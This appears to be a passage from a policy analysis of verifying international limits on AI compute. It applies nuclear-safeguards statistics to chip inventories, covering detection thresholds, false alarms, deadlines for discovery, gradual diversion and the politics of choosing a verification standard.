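Suppose a country declares 2 million H100e, and its rival wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 10,000 are missing, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Assume the errors in the accounts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, a measure of the curve's width.

If nothing is missing, the measured gap varies around zero and exceeds 1.645σ only 5 per cent of the time, so the rival sets the alarm there. If an amount M is missing, the measured gap varies around M and falls below M − 1.645σ only 5 per cent of the time. To catch 95 per cent of such losses, that lower value must be no smaller than the alarm level:

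M − 1.645σ ≥ 1.645σ, and therefore σ ≤ M ÷ 3.29.

For M = 10,000 H100e, σ can be at most about 3,040, or 0.15 per cent of the declared stock. The alarm level is then 5,000, half the amount the rival wants to detect. Burr, Bonner and colleagues derive the same rule in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, with the factor rounded to 3.3. The factor rises to 3.61 if inspectors also want an alarm when there is more material than the records show.

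The table shows what happens when the accounts are less accurate and the false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent.

| Standard deviation | Alarm level (H100e) | Chance of noticing 10,000 missing | Smallest loss noticed 95% of the time (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (3,040) | 5,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 0.25% (5,000) | 8,200 | 64% | 16,500 |
| 0.5% (10,000) | 16,500 | 26% | 32,900 |
| 1% (20,000) | 32,900 | 13% | 65,800 |

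A standard deviation of 1 per cent in B's estimate of A's 400,000 chips is 4,000 chips, which puts the alarm level at 6,580. The gap of 6,000 would not trigger an alarm, although it is twice the tolerance. If 2,900 chips were missing, B would have about an 18 per cent chance of noticing. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, B would have to cut the standard deviation to about 880 chips, or 0.22 per cent.

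Making the test stricter in other ways requires a smaller improvement in accuracy than lowering M. If the larger country's rival wanted 99 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, σ would have to fall from 3,040 to about 2,150. If it kept the original percentages but lowered M to 1,000 missing chips, σ would have to fall to 304, or 0.015 per cent of the stock.

### When the formula fails

Burr and colleagues justify the normal distribution by the large number of measurements in a nuclear plant's accounts. When many small, independent errors are added, some cancel out and the total tends towards a bell curve. Suppose the 2 million H100e arrived in 1,000 shipments of 2,000 each, and B's figure for each shipment has an independent error of 2 per cent, or 40 chips. The error in the total is 40 × √1,000, or about 1,260 chips. But if B estimated every shipment from the same sales figure,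 and that figure is 2 per cent too high, the errors don't cancel and the total is wrong by 40,000 chips, however many shipments there were.

Chip records also contain a few very large errors, as when analysts count a big order twice or assign it to the wrong country. These errors make extreme gaps more common than the bell curve predicts, so the actual false-alarm rate may be well above 5 per cent.

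Another assumption is that B knows σ. Inspectors estimate it from past inspections, and with few of those the estimate is poor. Burr and colleagues consider a case with three past inspections, each with ten paired measurements, one by the operator and one by the inspector. If inspectors treat their estimate of σ as exact, they have only a 38 per cent chance of keeping false alarms to 5 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure, they have to raise the alarm threshold from 1.65 times the estimated σ to between 2.5 and 4.2 times, depending on how much of the error is shared by the measurements in one inspection. With a higher threshold, they miss more real losses. For the first chip inventory under a new agreement, inspectors would have no past inspections from which to estimate σ.

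The formula also doesn't help with smuggled chips that are missing from both sides' figures, because they don't widen the gap.

### What an alarm should lead to

Repeating a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate makes at least one false alarm increasingly likely. With one independent test a year, the chance is 40 per cent over ten years. With four a year, it is 19 per cent in the first year alone. Many alarms may also be false if cheating is rare. If one declaration in ten hides enough chips to give the test a 95 per cent chance of detecting them, about two-thirds of alarms will be genuine. If only one declaration in a hundred does, about one alarm in six will be genuine.

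An alarm should therefore start an investigation, and sanctions should wait for the result. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms interrupt work at nuclear plants and may lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues for accepting more false alarms anyway. He compares this to airport security after the September 2001 attacks, when most people came to see an occasional false alarm as acceptable for the sake of preventing a disaster.

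The argument seems stronger for chips than for plutonium, at least at declared sites. Inspectors can resolve many false alarms by recounting the chips, without shutting down a plant and scraping powder out of its machinery. The argument is weaker for a gap in national totals, because B may have to ask to search places that A says contain no chips, and A may suspect B of spying.

### How soon discovery has to come

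An accurate test is useless if its result arrives after A has finished the forbidden work. B has to discover the project and stop it, so

discovery time + response time < C ÷ (N × P × u),

where the right-hand side is the chip-count formula rearranged to give the length of a run. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 hidden H100e at 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 145 days. On 10,000 it is 1,447 days, or about four years. The last column of the table assumes that B needs 60 days to confirm a finding and make A stop.

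| Hidden stock | Time to finish 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Latest useful discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 29 days | None: the response takes too long |
| 100,000 H100e | 145 days | Day 85 |
| 50,000 H100e | 289 days | Day 229 |
| 10,000 H100e | 4.0 years | After 3.8 years |

A smaller tolerance can therefore allow slower detection. If B's checks reliably rule out more than 10,000 hidden H100e, any stock they miss would need about four years to finish the run, so B can wait for an annual inventory. If they rule out only stocks above 100,000, the chips they miss could finish the run between two annual inventories. A smaller project also has to stay secret for longer. Suppose informants and intelligence agencies have a 3 per cent chance each month of exposing a project, whatever its size. They would have about an 8 per cent chance of exposing the 100,000-chip project in time, and about a 75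 per cent chance of exposing the 10,000-chip project in time. In reality, the smaller project would employ fewer people and be harder to find each month, so the gap between the two probabilities would be smaller.

The deadline depends heavily on which activity is forbidden. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, every time in the table would be one-fiftieth as long, and even 10,000 H100e would finish in 29 days, before B could respond. Better algorithms also shorten the longest deadlines. Suppose they improve threefold a year and the covert team learns of every improvement. The team could then wait 16 months, start with better methods and have an equally good model after about two and a quarter years in all, instead of four.

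Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines another reason for deadlines to shrink. In the model, two rival countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The weaker country is six months behind. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheats after a year of compliance, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Discovering the cheating ten months after it began would be in time only in the first case. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the effect would be much weaker for a hidden stock that can't grow.

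Nuclear accounting has often been too slow for deadlines like these. Lyman describes a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, where solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped from a broken pipe. The plant's accounts showed the first sign of trouble after eight months, and staff needed another month to confirm a leak. At a French plant in Cadarache, European inspectors reported an unacceptable amount of unaccounted-for plutonium in 2002 and accepted the operator's explanation about two years later. Cochran's complaint that a month is too short for diplomacy also concerns the time needed after a warning. A treaty therefore needs a time limit for the response as well as for detection.

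### Sudden and gradual diversion

A could build up its hidden stock quickly, by emptying a declared hall of 100,000 H100e in a week, or slowly, by reporting a few thousand working chips as scrapped every year. Nuclear inspectors call these abrupt and protracted diversion.

Frequent checks work best against abrupt diversion. If inspectors return every month, they find the empty hall well before day 85, and a rough count is enough because the loss is so large. But Burr and colleagues report that frequent tests are slightly worse than a single yearly test at detecting a slow loss, because each test covers only a small part of the loss. Chip inspectors would therefore need both frequent and annual checks, as nuclear inspectors do.

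Even annual accounts can miss a diversion spread over several years if inspectors treat each year separately. Burr and colleagues describe a state that takes half a significant quantity in one year and half in the next, which lowers the chance of detection in both years. Suppose the country with 2 million declared H100e removes 4,000 a year. With the standard deviation of 3,040, the alarm level is 5,000, so each year's loss falls below it. After five years the country has 20,000 hidden H100e, twice the amount the test was meant to catch, and could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two years.

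Adding up the gaps makes this much harder. If the yearly errors are independent, the standard deviation of a five-year total is 3,040 × √5, or about 6,800, while the real loss grows fivefold. A test of the total has about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the missing 20,000. Five separate yearly tests, with the same overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, together have only a 58 per cent chance. B must therefore never accept A's latest declaration as a new baseline just because that year's gap was small.

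Inspectors who waited five years for the total would catch a larger theft too late, so nuclear statisticians also use a running total known as Page's test. After each accounting period, inspectors subtract a fixed allowance for ordinary error from the gap and add the result to the running total, resetting it to zero if it turns negative. A large allowance with a low alarm level suits sudden losses, and a small allowance with a high alarm level suits slow ones. Burr and colleagues consider it reasonable to run both together.

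### Three inspections or seven

The formulas show how accurate and fast B's checks must be, but only after someone has chosen M, the detection probability, the false-alarm rate and the time allowed for a response. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these choices are political, citing the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so both sides expected some on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, not a technical result. The sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

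Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which she argues that monitoring capability alone doesn't determine what counts as adequate verification. Technical evidence about the limits of instruments and the drawbacks of evasion narrows the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose within it. For example, opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and other traces the test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters of the ban stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of getting caught.

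Daley expects the same dispute over compute. Somebody can always describe a smaller hidden cluster, or one spread over more buildings, and demand that inspectors be able to find it. Some of these objections will expose real faults, while others will be "killer amendments", which look technical but serve to make an agreement impossible. A demand to detect 1,000 missing chips instead of 10,000 could easily have this effect, because it sounds modest but, under the accounting formula, requires accounts ten times as accurate.

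Stricter demands also make the other side less willing to agree, because inspectors need more access to meet them. Inspectors could learn from detailed records of chip use how a laboratory trains its models or which sites do military work. The inspected state then restricts access, uncertainty grows, and opponents at home cite that uncertainty to justify still stricter demands. Daley proposes designing monitoring to confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible, and testing claims about evasion against scenarios the parties agree on beforehand. Scientists from many countries did similar joint work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, and AI negotiators don't have that long.

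### Effective verification

During the late Cold War, American officials called verification of nuclear treaties "effective" if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the violator any benefit. A 1989 US government assessment of START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, cited by Gan, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

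Negotiators can use this standard to answer a killer amendment. Someone who objects that A could hide 1,000 chips also has to show that those chips would change the balance before B could act. In this section, M is the smallest significant violation, and the deadline formula defines "in time".

It doesn't remove Daley's problem, though, because the parties still have to decide what is significant. With nuclear weapons they had some basis for agreement, since a few hidden missiles would make little difference between countries that could destroy each other anyway. Governments don't agree on whether a secret AI project would bring a small temporary lead or permanent dominance, so they could also disagree on whether 3,000 hidden chips would be trivial or fatal.

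### A strict standard or a fair chance of detection

The case for a strict standard is that one success might be irreversible. If a covert project could produce an AI that nobody can control or that gives its owner lasting power over every other country, catching later violators would not undo the harm. Even with a 95 per cent chance of detection, one attempt in twenty would go undetected on average.

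The reply is that inspectors don't have to catch every attempt if the risk of being caught deters governments from trying. The IAEA counts deterrence among its aims and says plainly that absolute assurance is impossible. Gan's model puts a figure on it. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that gets caught ends up in the race. If the chance of detection is 32 per cent, cheating is worth on average

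0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5,

the same as complying, so any greater chance makes cheating a bad bet. But Gan also points out that if a government cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

To reduce the chance of missing a violation to 5 per cent, the two countries would need almost eight times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and would race rather than spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, spending 1.5 buys at most about a 49 per cent chance of detection within the first year's 12-month window. Demanding a 95 per cent chance would therefore end the agreement and bring back the race it was meant to prevent. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could afford a chance of about 74 per cent.

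Gan invented these values for illustration, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If a successful breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, detection would have to reach 83 per cent to deter it. People who fear an irreversible success usually think a breakout would be worth that much, so on their assumptions even deterrence requires fairly strict verification. Harsher penalties lower the detection probability needed. If a caught cheat ended up with −5 instead of 1.0, a 9 per cent chance of detection would be enough, provided that the other governments were willing to impose the penalty. The model also assumes that every finding is true, so it leaves out the risk that a false alarm restarts the race.

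The same accounts can meet both standards, but for violations of different sizes. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, accounts with a 32 per cent chance of revealing 10,000 missing chips have an error with a standard deviation of about 8,500 H100e, nearly three times what 95 per cent detection allows. These accounts would still reveal a loss of 28,000 with 95 per cent probability. That many chips would take about 17 months to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so an annual inventory and a 60-day response would be fast enough. They would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in ten days, so these accounts would be far too inaccurate for a strict halt.
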